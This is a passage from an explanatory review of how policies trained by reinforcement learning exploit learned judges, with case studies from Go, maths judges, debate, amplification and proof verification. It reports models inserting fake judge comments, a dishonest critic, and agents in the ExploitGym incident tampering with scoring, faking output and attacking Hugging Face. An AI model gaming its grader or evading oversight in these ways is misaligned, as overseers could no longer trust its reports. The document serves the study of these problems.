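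But the judges' shared mistakes had large effects. The judges were especially doubtful about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 right answers about them in the training set. On questions outside that set, the Llama model it trained then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known. Training with a majority vote of five judges removed 85% of these answers from one model and 95% from the other. The models weren't exploiting anything, since the judges were rejecting good answers. The researchers found that neither overall accuracy nor the rate of "I don't know" revealed the problem, and a second judge with the same doubts wouldn't have either.

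Yue and Vance also trained models with a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and those models kept answering the questions about former states. The comparison can't separate the effect of a judge's strength from the effect of its leniency, because Sonnet used its default threshold, and a 9-billion-parameter judge did no damage at its default threshold either.

A policy trained with a small judge distilled from a large one doesn't always exploit it, even in a long training run. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) distilled a frontier model into an 8-billion-parameter judge of step-by-step instructions for everyday tasks. The judge saw a reference procedure and checked for any failure that would stop the user from reaching the goal, such as a missing waiting period in a property sale. After 1,000 training steps with this judge, three policies had each improved by more than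 10 points, and they kept most of that gain when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them instead.

Those two graders could in principle have been vulnerable to the same exploit as the small judge. But Chang and colleagues also ran 12 standard benchmarks covering other skills and found no systematic decline. A policy that had learned to refuse ordinary requests would probably have done badly on them. The reference procedure may have helped, because it let the judge compare the policy's answer with something the policy couldn't alter.

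## Weak adversaries that beat superhuman Go programs

The board game Go provides a very clear case of a weak player learning to beat a far stronger one. Its rules determine who won, whereas when a language model fools its judge, people can disagree about how good the answer was.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo was the strongest openly available Go program when this research began. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. KataGo can also search by looking ahead at possible continuations before it moves. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move.

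Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human with more than about 128 visits. They trained an adversary that won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo playing with 4,096 visits. But a Go novice on the team beat the adversary, and after more than 2,300 online games against the public, it ranked as a beginner.

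### How the adversary learns

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. The adversary instead played against a frozen copy of KataGo, called the victim, and learned only from its own moves in those games. It could run the victim's network on any position but had no access to its weights. The adversary's own network had about 1 million parameters, compared with the victim's 47 million.

When a normal Go program looks ahead, it uses its own network to predict its opponent's moves. The adversary's search predicted the victim's replies with the victim's network instead, so it could find moves that a sensible opponent would easily punish but the victim wouldn't.

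The adversary started with random weights, so it would have lost almost every game against a strong opponent. It could still learn something from losing, because its network was also trained to predict things like which player would end up owning each point. The researchers also used a curriculum. The adversary first played an early version of KataGo that had an equally small network and used no search. Once the adversary won more than half its games, it faced a later version. After ten such changes of opponent it played the strongest version, and the researchers then increased that version's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move. The curriculum is an example of the stepping-stone argument, since the adversary never had to beat a superhuman opponent from scratch.

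Training the adversary took about 1 million games, less than 2% of the number KataGo had played. It used 14% as much compute as KataGo's training, or 10% by a later estimate, mostly because the victim's long searches took so much compute. That is a small amount for beating the best program available, but it isn't trivial. For a frontier language model used as a judge, 10% of its training compute would be enough for a very long reinforcement-learning run.

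### Two exploits

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while the adversary's stray stones still prevented it from scoring most of its territory. In 250 of these games, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by 135 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by 86.

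Some people have dismissed this exploit as a technicality because human players would have agreed to remove the stray stones. The researchers reply that KataGo lost under the rules it had trained on and was set up to use.

The adversary's much smaller network predicted the results of these games almost perfectly, so KataGo's mistake didn't come from a lack of capacity. The researchers suspect that KataGo had never encountered such positions when playing itself. Gao and colleagues explained overoptimization in much the same way.

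The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while it still had useful moves, and the first adversary lost every game. They repeated the training against this protected version and got the second adversary, which won 97.3% of its games. This adversary places a small group of stones, lets KataGo form a ring around them, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo can usually save itself by capturing the group inside, which an amateur would see. But its network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

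### More search helped, but not enough

Search is KataGo's equivalent of a judge that thinks for longer before giving its verdict. It worked well against the passing exploit, which stopped succeeding once KataGo used 32 visits per move. The ring exploit was much harder to stop:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
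| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move even on a high-end home computer. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance, but the overall decline is clear.

A Go expert on the team also picked out ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But these positions came from games against an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained only against victims using up to 256 visits. After the adversary trained against victims that searched more, KataGo's last chance to win came earlier. It came 8.4 moves before the capture on average in 25 of the adversary's wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. The researchers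 took five more positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits. With a billion visits, it still chose a losing move in all five.

Extra thinking therefore protected KataGo much better against an adversary that hadn't trained against that extra thinking. This suggests that testing a judge with existing exploits may overstate the benefit of longer reasoning during training.

### Three defences

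KataGo's developer began training it on ring positions in December 2022. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each.

The first defence started a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions like those the adversary creates. The second alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the latest KataGo. The third was a newly trained program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might struggle with large rings. In a vision transformer, any part of the board can directly influence any other.

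| Defence | Fresh attack | Adversary's win rate | Attack's compute relative to the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Gift | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds, attacked by the final adversary | Ring | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
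| Nine rounds, attacked by a separate adversary | Ring | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

In the "gift" exploit, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The compute figures include the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from. Counting only the extra training, the attack on the May 2024 version took about 0.7% as much compute as training the victim. For the attack on the transformer, the figure was about 73%. That share is high by either measure, partly because the transformer itself had received little training.

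The defences worked against the attacks they targeted. After KataGo's developer added positions from two of the adversaries above to its training, their win rates fell from 65% to 3% and from 91% to zero. But the new attacks were often small variations on the ring, with a different shape inside it. KataGo's training against one ring didn't carry over to the next, although a person who knows how to escape one can escape them all. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries to find attacks also took 18 times as much compute as training the victim to defend against them.

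The transformer became better at Go as it trained, but also more likely to lose to the original adversary, which had never played it. Tseng and colleagues saw the same pattern in a convolutional network they trained for comparison. These results show that greater average skill doesn't necessarily make a program safer against a particular exploit. They don't prove that stronger programs have more weaknesses, since an attack designed for strong players may work best on them.

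Nothing published since then clearly changes this conclusion. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers, which cut the original adversary's success from 70% to 24% in a test based on 24 games. Those games came from the original research, so the test measured resistance to an old attack, and KataGo's extra training had also provided that resistance. In September 2026, the KataGo project reported that training was going well with new transformer networks. Nobody appears to have published a new attack on them yet.

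### General skill and learned optimization

Evidence from language models seems to support the idea that a capability gap protects the stronger side. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) found, across more than 600 pairings of models, that attacks succeeded much less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. Those attackers relied on their general skill, while the Go adversary had very little and learned from about a million games against its target.

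The adversary's results against other opponents show how much this matters. Without further training, it won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It was hopelessly outclassed by all three programs in ordinary play, but it had trained against only one of them. (Even a few wins are remarkable, since the best humans almost never beat these programs.)

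A weaker opponent wasn't necessarily easier to exploit. The adversary that used the passing trick won nearly every game against the latest KataGo network playing without search. As the adversary specialised, its win rate against a much earlier and weaker network fell to about 22%.

A policy trained with reinforcement learning is more like the Go adversary than like an attacker relying on general skill. A judge's greater ability may protect it well against a model that tries to fool it in a few attempts, but much less against one that trains on its verdicts.

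An exploit found in training can be reused without repeating the search. For example, answers that fooled a small judge also fooled larger ones. The Go expert learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games and, playing without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat almost anyone. Other people have since used the attack against several more programs.

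### How closely a judge resembles KataGo

KataGo's losses don't by themselves show that a policy will learn to fool a much stronger judge, because the two situations differ in several ways.

It isn't obvious whether a judge is easier to exploit than a Go program. The Go attack works only if the victim builds the ring, and the victim has many chances to detect the danger over a game of hundreds of moves. A policy in training chooses every word of its answer, and the judge usually gives only one verdict, after the answer is finished.

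The adversary also learns far more about its victim than a policy trained with GRPO learns about its judge. It usually searches with 600 visits per move, and about half of them use the victim's network. If it makes 100 moves in a game, it checks how the victim would respond about 30,000 times. A GRPO policy typically gets one score per answer and never learns how the judge would react to a half-written one. The adversary trained on a million games, about as many as the answers in one of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, but each game revealed much more about the opponent. This is a good reason to expect ordinary training to find exploits more slowly than the Go adversary did.

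The adversary also had the advantage of a curriculum, which a frozen judge doesn't provide. But partial credit or training against a weaker judge first can play a similar role.

The policy's starting point may also protect the judge. The Go adversary began with random play and had no skill to lose, whereas a language model already answers many questions well and often trains with a KL penalty, which discourages it from moving far from its starting point. Tseng and colleagues started one adversary from a copy of the original KataGo victim. Its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point other adversaries had clearly improved. It might have improved later, but the result suggests that a competent player can be slower to discover a strange strategy.

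A competent adversary can still learn an exploit, however. In another run, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that already knew some Go, having started as an early version of KataGo, against the version that could rarely pass. It learned to create stand-offs in which the first player to move loses stones. The unprotected KataGo could pass and won, but the protected version had to move and lost, so the safeguard had created a new weakness. The human expert's wins also show that the ring attack doesn't require the adversary's otherwise poor play, so keeping a policy close to competent behaviour might not prevent every exploit.

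The adversary also had no realistic chance of beating KataGo by playing well, so training could reward it with a win only for exploits. When a policy can often answer a question correctly, training rewards honest answers as well as exploits. Go is therefore most like the questions a policy almost never gets right, which are also the only ones on which Lyu and colleagues' policies learned to exploit their judges.

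The rules of Go determine the winner, so the adversary had to win the game to earn its reward, even if KataGo's network estimated a 99% chance that KataGo would win. A model trained against a judge has an easier task, because the judge's score is its reward even when that score is wrong.

Even in Go, the training set-up allowed a different kind of exploit. While training the adversary that discovered the gift, Tseng and colleagues noticed that it was dragging games out to a limit of about 900 moves, when the program scored the unfinished board. They worried that it could win this way from positions it would have lost if play had continued. Because they knew what a real win was, they could fix this by counting such games as losses. The share of games that reached the limit then fell from 59% to 22%, and a larger penalty brought it down to zero.

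## What happens when the policy overtakes its judge

After a million games, the Go adversary was still a beginner at ordinary Go. A language model, by contrast, usually gets better at its task during training, so it may overtake a frozen judge that started out stronger.

In their August 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a judge that the policy would soon overtake. They did this because they expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the training of the next.

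### A lead that disappears

The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled AIME competition problems, and the researchers kept half of them for testing. The judge had no reference answer. It saw the policy's written solution but not the hidden reasoning before it.

The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The policy started slightly below that, and its best accuracy during training was 72.6%. The gap between them can be measured on Wang's logit scale as the judge's logit minus the policy's, using the judge's solving rate in place of its AUC. If the policy started at 64% (an invented figure), the gap went from +0.12 to −0.28. A policy trained on true answers reached 77.3%, which would put the gap at −0.53.

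The judge's accuracy at judging can change too, so a gap that developers measure before training can go out of date on both sides.

### Following the judge's accuracy

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the same counts for wrong answers. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and one that guesses scores about 0. In this invented example, the policy gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones both early and late in training.

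| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (TP) | 60 | 68 |
| Right answers rejected (FN) | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong answers accepted (FP) | 6 | 24 |
| Wrong answers rejected (TN) | 24 | 6 |
| Average reward | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Correct verdicts | 84% | 74% |
| MCC | 0.64 | 0.29 |

The reward rises by 0.26 although the policy is no better at mathematics. The judge's share of correct verdicts falls by only 10 points, because a judge that accepted everything would still be right 70% of the time. The judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) falls by more than half.

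In the real runs, the reward kept rising and the MCC fell steadily. Accuracy rose to its peak and then declined.

The researchers also read the policy's answers and found that it had learned to rely on shortcuts, use authoritative language, call problems flawed, and insert comments written as if by the judge or by a critic who had found no mistakes. These fake comments appeared in about 90% of answers by 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%.

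In one published case, the policy was solving a problem in which a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to a pile in order during the day, and a secretary types from the top whenever there is time. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The policy assumed that letter 9 always comes first in the afternoon, which gives 2^7 = 128 orders. The right answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 already or may type it at any later point. The policy's solution also described an imaginary judge who found the logic clean, and called the result an "easy win". The real judge repeated the faulty argument and accepted it.

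The policy was told in its prompt that a judge would rely on its explanation and might be less capable than the policy, so it didn't have to discover that it had a judge. This makes the experiment a harder test than one where the prompt contains only the question.

The judge also checked less as training went on. Its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Its weights never changed, so something in the policy's answers must have made it less careful. The policy was also getting better at mathematics, which put the judge at a further disadvantage.

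### Whether the crossing causes the decline

The policy passed the judge's accuracy of 66.7% early on and then gained about another six points, so overtaking the judge doesn't seem to explain the decline. Training with a judge can keep improving a policy that already solves more problems than the judge does.

However, accuracy may start to fall only some time after the trouble begins. The policy could have been learning mathematics and exploits at the same time, with its improvement in mathematics hiding the damage for a while. The steady fall in MCC fits that explanation. Since the policy started only just behind the judge, it overtook the judge almost at the start of training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of overtaking the judge from the effect of training itself.

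There is also no obvious reason for a sudden change when the policy's average accuracy passes the judge's 67%. Suppose the policy's successes were unrelated to the judge's. A policy that solved 60% of problems would then be right where the judge was wrong on 0.60 × 0.33, or about 20%, of all problems. At 73%, the figure would be 24%. The true figures are probably lower, because both models will find many of the same problems hard, but there is no jump at 67%. For any one answer, whether the judge can solve that problem matters more than which model has the higher average.

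Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. The policy exploited this judge faster. But the change made the judge less accurate and put it further behind the policy, and either could be the reason. Wang found little support for the idea that the gap between judge and policy matters, but acknowledges that the study didn't cleanly test a judge weaker than its policy.

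One variation made the policy start out much weaker by instructing it to give wrong answers. With the weakened judge, this policy took longer to begin exploiting than the ordinary one did. The researchers think it spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore the instruction, and by then its reward was so high that exploits could add little. A protective effect from the wider gap between policy and judge would also explain the delay.

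Another result suggests that the policy would eventually turn to exploiting its judge even if it never overtook it. With true answers as the reward, the policy did much better on its training problems than on new ones. With the judge as the reward, the gap was much smaller. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick for fooling the judge works on almost any question, while a mathematical skill helps with only some. If so, a policy could run out of mathematics that it can easily learn while tricks still raise its reward.

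Several experiments could settle the matter:

- **Start copies of the policy at different levels.** Copies that solved 40%, 55% and 66% of the problems could train against the same judge. If the crossing is the trigger, all three should start exploiting the judge just after they pass 67%. If opportunity matters more, the weakest copy might start first, because it writes the most wrong answers.
- **Split the problems by whether the judge can solve them.** If the judge's false-positive rate rises as much on problems it can solve as on the others, its lack of mathematical ability isn't the main cause.
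- **Have the judge mark answers from the policy trained on true answers.** That policy passes the judge by a wider margin, but nothing rewards it for fooling the judge. If the MCC falls just as much, better solvers may simply be harder to judge.

To time the start of exploitation precisely, Lyu and colleagues had the policy answer the same 100 problems twice at every 10th step and subtracted the judge's initial errors. In one check, they built a judge that accepted every answer without a box around the final result. The policy began to exploit this judge at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers.

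### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues mainly wanted to test a remedy called debate. The policy writes a solution, and then the same model, with a different prompt, writes a critique of it. The judge reads both and decides whether the solution's final answer is right. If the solution earns a reward of r, the critique earns 1 − r, so the critic gains whenever it persuades the judge to reject an answer. Training improves the model in both roles, while the judge stays frozen.

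In one published example, the policy gave a number as the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. The critic's rebuttal was that no three positive numbers could produce that value, and the judge rejected the answer.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell while the reward rose |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | Stayed roughly level |
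| True answers | 77.3% | Stayed roughly level |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge-only set-up and training on true answers, calculated as (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6). The researchers put the probability that debate has a higher peak than the judge-only set-up at 99.9%, but they say this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to one question as independent. They ran the judge-only set-up three times, debate four times and training on true answers once.

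The steadiness after the peak is the more useful result for a developer who can't tell when the peak occurs. The policy in the debate runs overtook the judge by a wider margin and didn't decline, so overtaking the judge is evidently not enough to cause a collapse, though the critic arguably made the judge stronger. Slower learning may also explain some of the steadiness, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions.

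The critic wasn't honest. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded with any version of the prompt, because conceding earned no reward. Kenton and colleagues compare the ideal critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth is. Developers would keep only the policy's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so a dishonest critique does no direct harm.

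A dishonest critic can still improve training if its attacks lower the scores of wrong answers more than those of right ones. Suppose the judge alone gives right answers an average of 0.90 and a polished wrong answer 0.95, and the critic's attacks reduce those scores to 0.60 and 0.20. GRPO rewards answers by how they score relative to each other, so training now favors the right answers even though every score fell.

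The critic can also exploit the judge. In early runs without length limits, its critiques grew much longer, the judge rejected almost every solution, and the policy's accuracy collapsed. The researchers fixed this by penalising critiques of more than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The critic still used bold type and capital letters and described errors as catastrophic. Against the weakened judge, it made up quotations from the solution. A word limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake properly.

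Adding a third turn, in which the policy answers the critique, helped when the judge was weakened but made no difference with the standard judge. The policy trained with the weakened judge and the extra turn was nearly as accurate as the one trained with the standard judge and a single critique.

Some other remedies failed. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster exploitation. Making the policy write in short numbered steps lowered the policy's peak. A frozen critic was no better than no critic. This makes sense because a frozen judge and a frozen critic together are another fixed grader, while a critic in training can learn to criticize whatever the policy has started doing.

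Debate also depends on the critic knowing something that the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without training, on programming problems and visual puzzles. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. It helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. A policy that overtakes its judge may therefore become a more useful critic. But the same researchers add in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that the judge must be above a minimum level of capability for debate to help.

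Another test by Kenton and colleagues showed the judge's limits. A critic can identify the right verdict and still fail to convince the judge of it. Their critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when they trained it with true answers, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth.

Contrary to the strong-judge position, Kenton and colleagues hypothesise that strong optimisation will exploit any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent", unless something extra prevents it. Every policy they trained with the judge alone learned to exploit it. But their judges started no stronger than the policy, so these runs are poor evidence about a judge that stays much stronger. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, held up well against a much smaller policy when it graded one criterion at a time.

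### Whether abler policies exploit a fixed reward more

If a more capable policy finds more of a judge's mistakes, exploitation should get worse as the policy improves, whether or not it ever overtakes the judge. The classic evidence is in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, for which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different sizes in four simulations (road traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and a video game) with nine deliberately flawed rewards. Larger agents earned a lower true reward in five of the nine cases. In four of those, the drop was sudden, which they call a phase transition.

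In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The true aim was short journeys, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small agents merged, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Large agents stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. Suppose 20 cars on the motorway travel at 30 metres per second, and a merging car would slow everyone to 28. If the car merges, the average speed is 28. If it stops, the average is (20 × 30 + 0) / 21, or about 28.6, so stopping earns a higher reward even though that car never completes its journey.

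A developer who had tested only small agents would have had no warning. The researchers tried several automatic detectors that compared an agent's behaviour with that of a trusted one, but each had an AUC below 0.60 on at least one task, not much better than guessing.

The pattern wasn't universal. In the video game, the agent was rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true measure was the game's score. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and scored more. In two of the five bad cases, whether the result was bad also depends on how one defines the true reward. The insulin agent, for instance, reduced patients' medical risk but raised costs, which Pan and colleagues counted as a failure because they had defined the true reward as cost.

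These results are hard to apply to language models and learned judges because the agents were small, started with no skills, and trained on hand-written formulas. A larger agent could carry out a strategy that a smaller one couldn't. But a language model needs no special skill to write "Thought Process:" and stop, which may be why larger policies were not consistently worse in the scaling and rubric experiments. Size could matter more for harder exploits, such as hiding a subtle error in a long proof.

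### Policies that study how they are scored

A more capable model might also manipulate its judge deliberately, which none of these experiments tested. Gao and colleagues left this possibility out of their 2022 study because their models were too weak for it. An incident at OpenAI shows that it is no longer safe to assume models are too weak to do this.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a secret string. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the secret strings without doing the tasks. The evaluation organisation METR examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

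The agents went further because they believed another model would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. They tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, alter their own records and tamper with the scoring. In at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, agents faked the displayed output of commands, though the cases the investigators noticed were small tests. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the scorer worked.

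This is clear evidence that current models can reason about a grader and put great effort into deceiving it. But OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained the string, so the agents gained nothing by trying to deceive a judge that didn't exist. The result doesn't show whether they can fool a strong judge.

We also learn little from it about how training produces such behaviour, because the incident happened during an evaluation and METR's investigation didn't cover the models' training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, the agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and training reinforced this. OpenAI writes only that this "may have contributed" to what the model did later. Probing files, networks and tools, as those agents did, is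 also different from writing an answer that a judge overrates.

The tasks resemble the rarely solved problems on which Lyu and colleagues' policies exploited their judges. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

This kind of reasoning matters to the strong-judge argument because it can produce exploits that would almost never appear by chance. The ExploitGym agents' theory of their scorer was wrong, and nothing corrected it for days. In training, each score would test the policy's latest guess, and the optimiser would reinforce the guesses that worked.

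## Ways to keep the judge ahead

If a policy can overtake a frozen judge, developers could try to improve the judge as the policy improves. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano worked out a plan for this in a series of posts between 2016 and 2018. In his plan, every model learns from an overseer that is more capable than the model because it uses many copies of the previous one.

### One round of amplification

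Suppose a person has trained a model by scoring its answers. The model is faster than the person but less capable. One round then has three steps:

1. The person takes a hard question and spends an hour on it, consulting the model thousands of times. They split the question into smaller ones, send those to copies of the model and combine the replies. Christiano calls this amplification.
2. The person and the copies together score the answers of a new model, which becomes more capable than the old one but runs just as fast.
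3. The person now works with copies of the new model, which makes a stronger overseer for the next round.

The overseer stays ahead by thinking for longer and dividing the work among copies of the model, rather than by being a larger network. The plan therefore works only if several copies can solve problems that one copy can't.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested the idea on five toy problems. In one, the model had to work out where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated up to 64 times. Two copies of a model that can follow only 32 shuffles can together follow 64. One finds where the item is after 32 shuffles, and the other finds where an item in that position goes after 32 more. After training on these combined answers, a single copy can follow all 64.

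The model learned the five tasks almost as quickly as it did from correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. But the problems were easy to split into parts, and a simple program did the splitting. The model also learned by copying the amplified answers, so it had no score to exploit. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, rates the risk that a model will exploit its helpers as low to medium for imitation, but high for learned reward models and for methods such as debate.

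### Why greater capability isn't enough

Christiano thought an overseer had to know more than the model about what makes an answer good. If it does, the model's best way to predict an answer's score is to estimate how good the answer is. This is a version of the strong-judge argument, but Christiano also saw that a more capable overseer can know less about a particular answer.

Christiano gave the example of a model that is asked to draw an original picture and instead alters an existing one. The model needs to have seen only that one picture, while an overseer would have to compare the drawing with every existing picture. He called the problem of giving the overseer the model's own knowledge "informed oversight". The overseer can check any picture the model looked up, but a picture memorised during training is stored somewhere in the model's weights, where it is much harder to find. The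 overseer could ask the model to explain itself, but an honest explanation will sometimes lower the model's score, which gives it an incentive to be dishonest.

Today's reasoning models write out much of their thinking, which a judge could read. But OpenAI has a policy against grading this reasoning during training, because a model might learn to write misleading reasoning that scores well.

Some inputs may reliably fool even a well-informed overseer, and Christiano treated these attacks as a separate problem. *Universality and security amplification* explains why adding more copies of the overseer doesn't solve it. Suppose ten copies vote, and each makes a random mistake 1% of the time. The chance that six or more are wrong at once is about one in 5 billion, but an argument that reliably fools one copy will fool all ten.

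Christiano proposed breaking each input into pieces so small that no copy sees the whole argument. He hoped the pieces would be too simple to fool anyone, so an attack would have to be much more complicated. The system would lose some abilities, since nobody can translate a sentence well without seeing all of it. He also warned that an overseer would still need informed oversight to protect itself from the model it is training.

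He measured an attack's complexity by how many queries someone would have to generate at random before finding it. He thought it fairly safe to assume that 100 million queries would contain no attack on a careful human overseer, but very unsafe to assume this for 10^30. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers are well below 100 million. But training doesn't search at random, and the language-model judges in the experiments above failed far sooner.

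Christiano also hoped that an overseer could watch the model think and notice when it was planning an attack. One reader objected that the attack might come from the training process instead. The model might think about something unrelated that happened to trigger a flaw in the overseer, and training would then reinforce that line of thought, so the overseer would have no plan to notice. The policy that learned to write only "Thought Process:" may well be an example. Another researcher replied that training changes a model gradually, so an amplified copy of an earlier version could look for the problem as it developed.

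### Checking proofs many times

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a similar approach to train a model to write mathematical proofs. A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key. Their judge, a verifier, lists the flaws in a proof and marks it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it is fundamentally wrong.

The verifier first learned from proofs that mathematicians had marked. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its mark and theirs, so it could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right mark for an invented reason. To prevent this, the researchers trained a meta-verifier to check whether the flaws were real and justified the mark, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The meta-verifier's average score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's marks stayed equally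 accurate. Because the meta-verifier's scores also affected the reward, some of the rise could come from the verifier exploiting the meta-verifier.

The prover, which is the policy here, then trained on the verifier's marks. It also had to assess its own proof:

reward = 0.76 × proof's mark + 0.24 × quality of self-assessment

If the verifier scores a proof 0, the prover receives a reward of 0 if its self-assessment rated the proof perfect, and 0.24 if it described the flaws accurately. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment receives a reward of 1.

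As the prover improved, the verifier was more likely to miss its mistakes in a single reading. The researchers therefore used extra checking to label the new proofs:

1. Run the verifier n times on each proof.
2. Whenever it reports a flaw, run the meta-verifier m times, and keep the report if a majority of those checks confirm it.
3. If at least k confirmed reports give the proof its lowest mark, use that mark as the label. If there are no confirmed flaws, label the proof 1. Discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.
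4. Train the verifier on these labels, then use it to train the next prover.

In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

If the readings are independent, a verifier that catches a flaw in only 10% of readings has a 99.9% chance of catching it at least once in 64. But repeated checking also produces more false alarms. If each reading had a 5% chance of reporting a nonexistent flaw, 96% of correct proofs would receive at least one false report, so the reports need checking too.

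Extra checking can't help with a flaw that the verifier never detects. The procedure labels a proof with that flaw 1, and the next verifier learns to accept the flaw. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but they give no figure. Retraining could therefore worsen the judge's consistent blind spots, even though more thinking time widens its lead on errors it sometimes catches.

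The final results suggest that the prover did learn mathematics. Experts judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. For these problems, the model started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. The proofs for the problems it fully solved passed all 64 checks.

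These results cover only the highest-scoring proofs for a small number of problems, so they don't show how often the verifier accepted wrong proofs during training. In another test, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its own verifier did the grading, so that result is less convincing.

The verifier had no size advantage over the prover, because each new prover started as a copy of the latest verifier. Having a separate verifier still helped. When the researchers asked a prover to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws.

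Sharing a model between the two roles has its own risk. Christiano warned that if an overseer consults the model it is training, the model could corrupt its own reward, which could then reinforce the corruption. One of his suggestions was to consult an older version of the model. Shao and colleagues later did something similar by finishing each verifier before training the next prover.

### Updating the judge at every step

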